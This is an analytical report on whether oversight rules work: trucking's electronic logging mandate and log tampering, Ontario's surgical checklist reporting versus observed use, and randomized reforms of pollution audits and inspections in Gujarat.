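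Direct evidence that pay affects safety is fairly weak. The best-known case is J.B. Hunt, a large trucking firm that raised its drivers' pay by an average of 39% in the 1990s. Belzer and colleagues (2002) found that the higher pay was associated with about 50% fewer crashes. But the firm had also stopped relying on inexperienced recruits and said it would keep only its safest drivers. The study lacked data on existing drivers' experience, so it could not establish whether higher pay made people drive more safely or attracted safer drivers. In another study, drivers paid by the hour were about 10% less likely to crash than those paid by the mile, but hourly drivers are also more likely to work local or regular routes and to sleep at home.

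No researcher has randomly assigned truck drivers to one form of pay or the other. The committee concluded that the evidence for a causal effect of pay on fatigue and crashes was "not persuasive".

In 2018 the Department of Transportation's inspector general estimated that each additional 15 minutes of waiting, or detention, raised the risk of a crash by 6%, which would mean an increase of about a quarter for an hour. The committee thought this was probably too high. The detention data came from only 28 carriers, and the wider population included FedEx and UPS, many of whose drivers work locally. The analysts also did not adjust for carrier size, although small carriers have more crashes for other reasons.

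### How many crashes come from long hours

The Large Truck Crash Causation Study, which the Department of Transportation published in 2006, is the main source on how many crashes involve tired drivers. Investigators collected about 1,000 variables on each of 967 crashes involving at least one truck of more than 10,000 pounds. They listed driver fatigue as an associated factor in 13% of cases and driving too fast for conditions in 22.9%.

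"Associated" here means that analysts judged the condition to be present at the time of the crash, not that they had shown it to be a cause. The list also includes brake failure (29.4%), the driver's use of prescription drugs (26.3%) and unfamiliarity with the road (21.6%). The percentages add up to far more than 100 because one crash can have several factors. The study listed the driver of the passenger vehicle as the principal reason in 56% of crashes between a truck and a passenger vehicle.

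If the 13% figure is about right, even a rule that eliminated fatigue could prevent at most about one crash in eight. An hours limit prevents far fewer, because drivers who obey it can still be tired for other reasons, such as untreated illness or driving at night. At one large firm, drivers who refused treatment for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, were 3.7 times as likely to have a serious preventable crash as healthy drivers. In an Australian study, driving between midnight and 6 a.m. was associated with three times the risk of a crash.

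Studies also disagree about how much more dangerous driving becomes near the 11-hour limit. Jovanis and colleagues (2011) compared the logs of drivers who had crashed with the logs of those who had not. Among truckload drivers, crash risk showed no upward trend until the 11th hour, when it tripled. Among drivers who carried several customers' smaller shipments, it started to rise after the fifth hour. Blanco and colleagues (2011), who put cameras and sensors in trucks, found that risk rose with hours of driving but differed little between the eighth and the 11th. All 11 hours are legal, so full compliance would not reduce any danger within them.

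The National Academies committee also analyzed 14 years of data on 1,365 carriers with at least 100 trucks. Carriers that relied heavily on leased owner-operators had more violations than carriers with employee drivers, but no more crashes. This could mean that violations are only weakly linked to crashes, or that leased owner-operators are more experienced and so crash less often. The result also raises doubt about the displacement theory. The main evidence for that theory is a rise in unsafe-driving citations, which may not mean more crashes if carriers can have more violations without crashing more.

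There is evidence on the other side. McCartt and colleagues (2008) surveyed drivers at weigh stations and found that those who had dozed at the wheel in the past week had about twice the odds of reporting days with more than 11 hours of driving. In a 1992 survey, three-quarters of drivers admitted to regularly breaking the hours rules, and 19% said they had fallen asleep at the wheel in the past month. The 13% may also be too low, because investigators can estimate a truck's speed from physical evidence but often have to take drivers' word for how much they slept.

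FMCSA itself seems to have expected a fairly weak link, since its forecast for the mandate came to only about 2% of crashes.

### How little extra speeding would cancel the benefit

The figures from the crash study give a rough idea of how displacement and a weak link could combine. Take 1,000 truck crashes before the mandate. By the study's percentages, 130 involve fatigue and 229 involve driving too fast for conditions. The calculation needs four assumptions:

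1. Fatigue caused all of the 130 crashes, and excessive speed caused all of the 229. This overstates both, since the study recorded associations.
2. In a third of the fatigue crashes, the driver was tired because of illegal hours. Nobody knows the real share, so the table also tries a tenth and all of them.
3. Crashes change in proportion to behaviour, so half as many hours violations means half as many of the crashes they cause.
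4. Mileage, weather and traffic stay the same.

A third of 130 is about 43, and halving the violations prevents half of those, or about 22 crashes. Driving too fast causes 229 crashes, so an increase of about 9% in those crashes would bring the total back to 1,000.

| Share of fatigue crashes due to illegal hours | Crashes prevented by halving hours violations | Rise in driving too fast that cancels the gain |
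|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 6.5 | 3% |
| One third | 22 | 9% |
| All | 65 | 28% |

The middle row's 22 crashes in 1,000, or 2.2%, are close to the 2% that FMCSA forecast. The increases in the last column are not large compared with the rise in unsafe-driving citations at owner-operators, which was 26% by the lowest published figure. If those drivers had driven too fast 26% more often, the extra crashes would have outweighed the gain in the first two rows and nearly matched it in the third.

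But citations are an imperfect measure of how people drive, and "too fast for conditions" is not the same as speeding, because a driver can be under the limit and still too fast for rain or fog. The calculation therefore shows only that displacement could have cancelled the benefit without a dramatic change in driving, not that it did.

### Waiting that counts as rest

An ELD cannot detect whether a driver is working or resting while the truck is parked, so a driver stuck at a dock for three hours can record the time as off duty. That does not normally stop the 14-hour clock, but the three hours don't count toward the weekly limit of 60 or 70 hours, and the driver can use them later for paid driving. The National Academies committee, citing Levy's book, notes that drivers can still record dock time this way under the mandate.

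If a driver's log shows 60 hours of work in a week and the driver spent another 12 waiting at docks, the driver actually worked 72 hours. In the 2010 survey, truckload drivers reported working an average of 65 hours a week. The survey was done before the mandate, but most of those drivers earned nothing extra for waiting then either.

Hidden waiting time matters for safety because total working time seems to add to fatigue even when much of it is not spent driving. In Blanco and colleagues' study, some drivers combined several hours of other work with driving, up to the 14-hour limit. Their risk of a crash, near-crash or abrupt manoeuvre increased with the total time they had worked.

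This weakness can explain why the benefit was smaller than one would expect from the fall in violations. Before the mandate, drivers could hide both driving and waiting. Afterwards, they could hide only waiting, unless the device had been tampered with. Drivers' total working hours may therefore have fallen much less than their illegal driving did. The weakness cannot explain why crashes would have gone up, because paper logs had it too, along with others.

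### A market in false logs

In time, some drivers found ways to falsify driving hours as well. ELD makers certify their own products as meeting the federal requirements, and FMCSA then adds them to its public list. Critics had questioned this arrangement since before the mandate took effect (Lockridge, 2026, *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*). Device makers have an incentive to make falsification possible, because they sell to trucking firms and drivers, some of whom will pay more for a device that lets them drive longer.

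Services that alter logs then appeared. Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry*, about devices the agency removed in May 2026, describes sworn statements by drivers at a fleet of about 200 trucks. They alleged that the fleet's ELD came with an editing service that routinely gave them extra hours. FMCSA has made similar allegations against other providers. Drivers had falsified paper logs themselves. Falsification by the company that supplies the device, as alleged here, is harder for a roadside officer to detect.

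Enforcement has become much stricter since 2025. FMCSA revoked 38 devices that year, over 80% more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Securing Our Roads* (2026) lists tighter vetting of devices among the department's actions in December 2025. CDLLife's *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs* (2026) reports 79 revocations between the start of 2025 and 20 May 2026.

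Since 1 April 2026, inspectors have also been able to order a driver off the road, or "out of service", for a log falsified by tampering. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), which brings together enforcement officials and the industry, sets the criteria for these orders. Overdrive's *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation* (2026) explains that inspectors treat a false log as tampering if it prevents them from working out roughly when the driver actually drove and rested.

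Then, on 12 November 2026, FMCSA took more devices off its list than it ever had at one time. Lockridge explains that the agency revoked 121 devices and providers voluntarily withdrew another 12. Some reports give the total of 133, while others, such as FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026), count only the revocations. Carriers had 60 days to replace a revoked device.

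One of the removed devices was back on the list within a week, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA reinstates Forza ELD after temporary removal from approved device list* (2026). Not every removal is evidence of fraud, since a device can also fail to meet the technical or registration requirements. The rise in removals is therefore a poor measure of how much cheating there is, and it may have happened because cheating spread or only because FMCSA started to look for it.

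Removing a device from the list may not solve the problem either. *Uncovering the ELD Software Security Gaps* (Wilkens, 2026) reports that researchers at NMFTA, a freight industry association, believe dozens of registered devices may run on the same few software platforms. If FMCSA revokes one product, carriers may switch to another with a different name and the same faults. Two of the devices the agency revoked in May shared an address and an owner with the device in the drivers' sworn statements.

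Tampering probably explains little of why crashes did not fall after the mandate. The crash data in the study by Scott and his co-authors end in September 2018, while most of the evidence of organised tampering dates from 2025 and 2026. Some drivers may have cheated from the start, but there is no sign that enough of them did so in 2018 to hide a large safety benefit. Tampering matters more for later years, because a low violation rate in 2026 is weaker evidence of compliance than the same rate was in 2018.

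### Do carriers that tamper have more crashes?

In December 2026, CVSA published a study that appears to link false logs directly to crashes. Inspectors at that year's International Roadcheck, CVSA's annual three-day inspection drive, were told to look especially for tampering. They carried out 54,575 inspections across North America (FleetOwner, *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations*, 2026). The study combined the US inspections with two years of each carrier's crash records and inspection results. Carriers cited for tampering had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher than other carriers (Lockridge, *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*, 2026). Inspectors had also put their drivers out of service in 7.31% of cases, against 3.42% for other carriers (FleetOwner, *CVSA study links ELD tampering to higher crash rates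 and OOS violations*, 2026).

That makes a tampering citation a useful warning sign and a good reason for inspectors to look more closely at a carrier. It does not show that honest logs prevent crashes, and CVSA itself warns that the study found only associations. Firms that falsify logs probably cut corners elsewhere, since inspectors had also put these carriers' *vehicles* out of service more often. Falsifying logs can lead to tired drivers, but it doesn't explain defects such as worn brakes. Careless management, a lack of money, or whatever else left the trucks in poor condition could also account for many of the crashes.

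To see how large a gap this can produce, suppose that 20 of 100 carriers are careless and each have 2.5 times as many crashes as a careful carrier. Tampering has no effect on crashes, but 30% of the careless carriers do it, compared with 5% of the careful ones.

- The carriers that tamper are six careless ones and four careful ones. If a careful carrier's crash rate is 1, their average is (6 × 2.5 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 1.9.
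- The carriers that don't tamper are 14 careless ones and 76 careful ones, with an average of (14 × 2.5 + 76 × 1) / 90 = 1.23.

In this example, the first group's crash rate is 54% higher than the second's, almost exactly what CVSA found, even though accurate logs would not have prevented any crashes.

The crash records cover two years, but the citations come from three days in May, so nobody can tell whether the tampering began before the crashes. Drivers who falsify their logs to work longer also cover more miles, which might explain part of the gap in crashes. Part of the difference in out-of-service rates may be automatic, because tampering has itself been a reason to put a driver out of service since April 2026.

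One error probably runs in the other direction, because tampering is hard to detect and some of the carriers without a citation were doing it too. If tampering does cause crashes, their presence in the uncited group would hide some of the effect.

FMCSA's removal of so many devices in November could provide a better test, because thousands of drivers may have to switch devices at about the same time for a reason unrelated to their own recent crashes. Researchers could compare crashes per mile before and after the switch at the affected carriers and at similar carriers that kept their devices. If the rate fell only at the affected carriers, that would be much stronger evidence that honest logs prevent crashes. The test would fail if most of those carriers switched to other devices with the same software.

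### The proposed remedies

The American Trucking Associations (ATA), a trade group for trucking companies, wants independent organisations to certify devices, as they do in Canada. It published its plan a few days after FMCSA's November removals. Lockridge (2026) reports in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* that the plan has six recommendations, three of which ATA believes FMCSA could carry out fairly quickly without new regulations. ATA also cites CVSA's crash figure to support its case.

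Independent certification is a sensible alternative to self-certification because it takes the decision away from the company that profits from it. It would help less against a provider that alters logs after its device passes the test, so someone would still have to check devices in use. It also addresses only false records of driving. Even a device that recorded driving perfectly would depend on drivers to report their waiting time, and by Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning it might add to the pressure to speed.

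Regulators could limit truck speeds directly, but the U.S. Department of Transportation says its agencies have withdrawn their proposal to require speed limiters on heavy vehicles, on the grounds that trucks moving slower than the surrounding traffic were a safety hazard. That may be a fair objection to the rule as a whole, but the withdrawal leaves speeding, the most obvious form of displacement, without a national technical limit.

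FMCSA is meanwhile preparing to test whether more flexible hours would reduce the pressure. It announced two pilot programmes in September 2025 and plans to launch them fully in 2027. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026) describes both:

- The Split Duty Period pilot will let drivers pause the 14-hour clock. A driver stuck at a dock, or one who needs a nap, could then stop without losing driving time.
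- The Flexible Sleeper Berth pilot will let drivers divide their ten hours of rest into two periods of any length, as long as one includes at least five hours in a row in the truck's sleeping compartment.

A pause would remove much of the reason to speed after a long wait, but it would also let the working day run past 14 hours. Blanco and colleagues found that risk increases with total time worked, which suggests that the longer day could be dangerous if drivers spend the pause working or waiting. Flexible rest would let drivers sleep when they are tired instead of when the rules require it, but a driver who splits the rest into two five-hour periods may never get the seven hours of sleep that researchers consider adequate. Neither pilot includes pay for the time drivers spend waiting.

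Researchers will also struggle to measure the pilots' effect on crashes. In a trial run between April and June 2026, FMCSA tested the sleeper-berth programme's procedures with nine drivers from three carriers, who each took part for six weeks. In the study by Hickman and colleagues, trucks had about 0.57 serious crashes per million miles. At that rate, a driver who covers 100,000 miles a year would have one about every 17 years, and even 500 such drivers would have fewer than 30 a year in total. Researchers could not detect a change of 10% or 20% from so few crashes.

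The usual solution is to count near-crashes and hard braking as well, since these happen much more often. FMCSA has relied heavily on such measures when setting hours limits. They are quicker to collect than crash data, but researchers would still need to show that when hard braking changes under the new rules, crashes change by a similar amount.

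## Surgical checklists: near-complete reporting, little change in deaths

Hospitals count both their operations and the deaths that follow, so research on surgery avoids the problem of missing mileage data that weakened the trucking studies. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its 19-item surgical safety checklist in 2008. The operating team goes through it aloud during three pauses. The checklist is mainly an aid to memory and teamwork, but it becomes an oversight tool once hospitals must report how often their teams complete it.

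| Pause | When | What the team confirms | Harm this could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Before anaesthesia | Identity, procedure, site and consent; allergies; breathing risks; a working pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood; readiness for heavy bleeding | Allergic reactions, lack of oxygen, death from blood loss |
| Time out | Before the first cut | Everyone's name and role; patient, procedure and site again; expected difficulties; antibiotics within the past hour; scans on display | Surgery on the wrong patient or body part, infection |
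| Sign out | Before the patient leaves the room | Counts of needles, sponges and instruments; labels on samples; equipment faults; concerns about recovery | Objects left inside the patient, mislabelled samples, poor aftercare |

Some of these items are physical checks, while others are meant to start a conversation. A nurse who has spoken during introductions, for example, may find it easier to speak up later about a mistake. A tick on a form is weak evidence that such a conversation took place.

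### The pilot in eight hospitals

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, four in high-income countries and four in poorer ones. Each hospital recorded patient outcomes in a few operating rooms, introduced the checklist there over a week to a month, and then recorded outcomes for a second group of patients. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients to 0.8% of 3,955. Major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

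The hospitals received considerable help. The researchers told each local leader where the hospital's care fell short, supplied a training video, held a teleconference with each local team and visited every site. The local teams then taught the staff through lectures, written materials or direct guidance. Each hospital also had a full-time data collector with no clinical duties there.

Giving antibiotics at the right time explains part of the improvement. The share of patients who received them on time rose from 56% to 83%, and infections at the site of surgery fell from 6.2% to 3.4%. At one of the poorer hospitals, timely antibiotics rose from 30% to 96% and infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. That hospital accounts for more than a third of the total fall in complications, although the overall result stayed significant when the researchers left out any single site.

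The cause is less clear at one of the high-income hospitals, where complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Its teams were already carrying out all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients, and that figure did not change. Better communication might explain the drop, but the researchers could not measure how often teams held introductions and briefings. The Hawthorne effect, in which people do better work because they know they are being studied, might also explain it. The results held whether or not a data collector was in the room, which is some evidence against this, but the staff were learning a new procedure as part of a study either way.

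The evidence on deaths in rich countries was thin. The death rate at the four high-income hospitals fell from 0.9% to 0.6%. That is about 18 deaths before and 11 after, estimated from the figures for each site, and chance could easily produce a difference that small.

Health systems adopted the checklist without waiting for a larger study. Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks of publication. According to Lifebox's *Checking In On The Checklist*, a report by supporters of the checklist, facilities in 70% of the world's countries were using it a decade after its launch.

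### Ontario's reporting mandate

In July 2010 Ontario, Canada, began requiring hospitals to report how often they used a surgical checklist, and it published each hospital's figures. Typically a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether the team had completed the checklist for each operation. Hospitals reported 92% compliance for April to June 2010 and never less than 98% after that.

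Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used the province's health records to compare patient outcomes before and after 101 hospitals introduced the checklist. For each hospital, they compared a three-month period ending three months before the introduction with another beginning three months after it. They adjusted for differences in patients' age, health and type of surgery, among other things.

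| | Pilot, 8 hospitals | Ontario, 101 hospitals (95% confidence intervals) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before / after | 3,733 / 3,955 | 109,341 / 106,370 |
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% (0.66 to 0.76) |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% (0.60 to 0.70) |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% (3.76 to 3.96) |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% (3.71 to 3.92) |

The odds of death after the checklist was introduced were 0.91 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. Because deaths were rare, this means the death rate fell by roughly 9%, and the data are consistent with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. The study rules out a halving of deaths, but it does not show that the checklist did nothing. If the checklist caused the whole drop of 0.06 percentage points, it saved more than 60 lives in three months. But Urbach and his co-authors point out that surgical results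 tend to improve over time anyway.

Complication rates changed even less. Of 17 types, unplanned returns to the operating room became significantly less common, while deep vein blood clots and prolonged ventilator use became more common. With so many comparisons, a few such changes are likely by chance.

### Recorded and observed use

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, later asked whether the checklist was "Overpromised or Underdelivered?" The case for "underdelivered" starts with what clinicians said at the time. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists in 2011, including 17 from Ontario. Most said teams went through the checklist incompletely and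 inconsistently, and several said staff marked it as complete when it was not. An Ontario surgeon said nurses had a reason to do this: "otherwise the manager will say how come this case went ahead".

Only a small share of the people invited agreed to an interview, and those with complaints may have been more willing to talk. But researchers who watched operations elsewhere found the same thing. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) covers 294 operations at five UK hospitals, where the checklist was mandatory and hospital audits showed high compliance. Teams attempted the time out in 87% of operations but communicated all the required information in 55% of those attempts. They attempted the sign out in 9% of operations.

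Video lets researchers compare the record with the behaviour in the same operation. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, did this for 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital, where a nurse ticks off the items on a computer. The records showed that teams had completed 89% of items, but the videos showed 47%. In Belgium, Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026), in *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, found that staff in 212 procedures reported 95.5% of time-out items as done, while the recordings showed 46.8%. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out at all.

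The Copenhagen gap probably overstates how much care the patients missed. Møller and her co-authors counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so they did not count a nurse's silent check of the pulse oximeter. That standard is fair for the communication items, which have no effect unless somebody speaks, but too strict for the physical checks.

*Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026), a commentary on the Belgian study, identifies a flaw in ordinary audits that also applies to Ontario. The person who reports compliance often belongs to the team that is supposed to comply, and may be under pressure to report good results. A truck driver with a paper log is in a similar position, but a nurse who ticks every box may honestly believe that the team did what mattered.

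#### How much false records could explain

Suppose that the pilot measured the checklist's true effect and that Ontario's teams simply used it less than they reported. If the benefit is proportional to real use, then

expected fall in deaths = fall in the pilot × (real use in Ontario ÷ real use in the pilot)

Deaths in the pilot fell by about 47%. Ontario's confidence interval allows a fall of at most 20%, so real use in Ontario could have been at most 43% of real use in the pilot. The limit is 60% if the comparison is with the high-income hospitals, where deaths fell by a third. Ontario's central estimate of a 9% fall would require real use to be only roughly a fifth to a quarter of what it was in the pilot.

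Those are large shortfalls, because even with the checklist, the pilot's teams carried out all six measured safety steps for only 57% of patients. Nobody filmed operations in Ontario in 2010, so its real rate is unknown. The Copenhagen and Belgian figures make a big shortfall believable, but false records can explain the whole difference only if Ontario's teams did much less than the pilot's.

Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where patients with and without a completed checklist could be compared, because teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Compared with the period before, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients with a complete checklist and 57% higher for those with none. Much of that difference probably reflects how ill the patients were, since a team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip the checklist.

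### Low risk, short follow-up or an inflated pilot

Ontario's patients were at lower risk overall than the pilot's, since about 61% went home the same day and a fifth had eye surgery. Their lower risk cannot explain the small change in deaths, because nearly all the deaths were among inpatients. The inpatient death rate was 1.71% before the checklist, higher than the pilot's 1.5%, and fell to 1.58%. The death rate for emergency operations fell from 4.51% to 4.12%. Neither change was statistically significant.

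A better version of the argument is about care rather than risk. If Ontario's hospitals already gave antibiotics on time and confirmed each patient's identity, the checklist had little left to change. Completing it would then do little to prevent deaths, even if the records were perfectly honest. The pilot offers some support, since its most dramatic gain came at a hospital where most patients had not been getting antibiotics on time. Urbach and colleagues did not measure these steps, so it is unknown how much Ontario's hospitals could have improved.

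Short follow-up also does not convincingly explain the difference from the pilot. Haynes and colleagues started collecting their second set of data in the first week of checklist use, whereas Urbach and colleagues waited three months. The Ontario results were also similar over longer and shorter periods. If a change in how surgeons and nurses treat each other takes years, it could not have produced the pilot's results.

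The remaining possibility is that the early results overstated the benefit. The pilot had no comparison group, and fewer than 60 patients died before the checklist and just over 30 after it. Successful results are also more likely to be published. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. Chance alone would produce about five significant changes among 101 hospitals. If only the six had published, the checklist would have looked like a clear success.

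Urbach and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of three before-and-after studies, which estimated that deaths fell by between 24% and 58%. Ontario's confidence interval does not overlap with that range. Some exaggeration in the early studies and some box-ticking in Ontario explain the difference more easily than either does alone.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the checklist mostly blame how hospitals used it. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, wrote an editorial to accompany the Ontario study, and The Hospitalist reported his remarks under the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence may explain their result, and that more intensive team training or better monitoring might produce a larger effect. They note that, apart from the WHO pilot, the studies with large benefits either combined the checklist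 with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checklists that covered the whole hospital stay.

The defenders' main later example is a voluntary programme in South Carolina, which Haynes and different co-authors evaluated in 2017. Deaths after surgery fell at the hospitals that completed the programme, relative to the state's other hospitals. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than the pilot. But a hospital that volunteers for a long programme and finishes it probably has committed managers, who may also be improving other things. The early study of electronic logs in trucks had the same weakness.

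*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review by Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, selected 13 studies of sufficient quality. Deaths fell in 12 of the 13, and complications fell in nine of the ten that reported them. These counts give little indication of the size of the benefit, since Ontario's change from 0.71% to 0.65% would also count as a fall.

González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three meta-analyses of the checklist. All three associated it with fewer deaths and complications, but most of the underlying studies were observational, and he rated overall confidence in the results as "critically low". De Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, reviewed 25 studies, only two of which were randomised trials.

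### Training and reporting

The most reasonable lesson is that the same checklist can help when a hospital adopts it with training, but do little when the hospital only has to report using it. In the pilot, outsiders found the weaknesses in each hospital's care and helped staff correct them. Ontario's mandate rewarded a high reported compliance rate, which a hospital could reach without any conversation in the operating room.

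In Ontario, however, 97 of the 101 hospitals used an educational programme or other special effort to introduce the checklist, although the province required no formal team training. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that adopted it late. Enthusiasm and a little teaching were apparently not enough, and it is unclear how much training would be. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), another systematic review, found that few studies describe how teams complete the checklist, so researchers have little basis for comparing ways of introducing it.

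Hospitals can at least find out whether their teams are using the checklist. Brown, Bermingham and Vermeulen (2021), in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, describe a hospital in Adelaide, Australia, that revised its process over five rounds of testing and raised checklist use from 3.5% to 63%. They recommend watching operations in person, which takes more time than auditing paperwork but can reveal problems missing from the paperwork.

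## Pollution audits and inspections in Gujarat: which changes cut emissions

The trucking mandate and Ontario's reporting rule applied to nearly everyone at once, so researchers had to estimate what would have happened without them. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, a group of economists could compare factories with and without a new form of oversight, because from 2009 the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB), let them assign it by lottery. They also measured the pollution from the factories' pipes and chimneys and could check the official records against it.

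The Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) regulates about 20,000 plants. It limits the concentration of each pollutant, for example to 150 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of chimney gas. It can order a plant to close or tell the utilities to disconnect it. In the year before the first experiment, it had the water or electricity cut off at least once at about one in ten of the plants involved.

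### Auditors whom the plants chose and paid

Since 1996 a court order has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, takes samples and reports the results to the plant and GPCB. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, but several rules are meant to keep audits honest. Audit teams must renew their certificates every two years, no plant may keep the same audit firm for more than three years in a row, and auditors who file false reports can lose their licence.

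Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about $800. Many auditors evidently did not take all the samples they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform of this system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 of the plants had audits under new rules and the other 240 carried on as before. The reform had four parts:

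1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
3. Technical staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

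Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the dust limit, but the back-checks found that only 41% did. Auditors had also put 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, which is low enough to comply without looking too good. Only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range, so the auditors' readings are hard to explain by plants cleaning up just enough to comply and save money. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors often made up a plausible number without measuring anything.

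Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points. The reform cut this overstatement by 81%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully at the reformed plants, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors placed 39% of the reformed plants just under the dust limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

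#### Less pollution, lower reported compliance

About six months after the last audits, a survey team measured pollution at the plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits; a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For a common measure of organic waste in water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment elsewhere. If this pollutant fell by the average amount, it fell by about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

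The size of the effect is uncertain. Nearly all of it came from water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also raised the estimate, and capping the highest 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also far above average. This is a good reason to believe the readings, but an estimate that depends on so few plants could easily differ in another sample.

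Reported compliance was 83% under the old rules and 68% under the new ones, because auditors had stopped hiding violations. A regulator who looked only at the audit reports would have thought the reform had failed. Even an accurate compliance rate would have missed most of the improvement. In the final survey, about 60% of readings at the reformed plants were within the limit, against 57% at the comparison plants, and chance could explain that difference.

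GPCB's penalties explain how pollution could fall without much change in compliance. When its inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, the agency threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Once auditors began reporting truthfully, a plant at 12 times the limit had a strong reason to come down to four times, but much less reason to go further. It would then have cut its pollution by two-thirds and still count as a violator.

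#### Which part of the reform worked

Because the first three changes started at the same time, nobody can separate their effects. The bonus pay for accuracy started a year later. Reported pollution at the reformed plants then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. But the researchers did not randomise when the bonus started, so something else that changed at the start of that year might explain the increase.

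Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could accept a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, which would work against the back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. This is plausible, and it implies that a government that adopts only the cheapest part of the reform should not expect the same result.

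### Twice as many inspections

GPCB also sends its own inspectors to plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that overlapped with the audit reform. The researchers doubled the rate of these visits at 480 plants, chosen by lottery rather than by the inspectors, and compared those plants with 480 others.

Compliance improved only slightly. In a final survey, the share of readings within the limit was 3.7 percentage points higher than the 61.4% at plants with neither change (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”*). Average pollution was 0.02 standard deviations lower, with a margin of error of about 0.17 either way. A modest reduction is therefore possible, but one as large as the audit reform's 0.21 is unlikely.

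The supplement also gives results for higher thresholds, which indicate how each policy affected plants at different pollution levels. The table's last two columns show the effect of each policy on its own, in percentage points.

| Readings below | Plants with neither change | More inspections | Audit reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legal limit | 61.4% | +3.7 | +2.9 |
| Twice the limit | 81.3% | +1.4 | +1.5 |
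| Five times the limit | 92.8% | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Ten times the limit | 97.5% | 0.0 | +1.7 |

Extra inspections seem to have moved some plants from slightly over the limit to just under it, but had no visible effect on the worst polluters. The audit reform reduced the share of readings above ten times the limit from 2.5% to 0.8%. The inspections would look like the better policy if judged by the compliance rate alone. The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. Of the eight figures, only the first for inspections and the last for audits pass even a lenient test of statistical significance, and chance alone would produce about one such result. But the pattern agrees with the separate finding that the audit reform cut pollution most at the dirtiest plants.

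#### Why the extra visits missed the worst polluters

When inspectors choose which plants to visit, they tend to visit dirtier ones. In the year after the final survey, comparison plants with readings above five times the limit received 0.67 more inspections than plants within the limit, against an average of about 1.4 inspections. GPCB had not seen the survey, and its own recent readings did not explain the difference, so the inspectors must have had other information, perhaps from visible smoke or neighbours' complaints.

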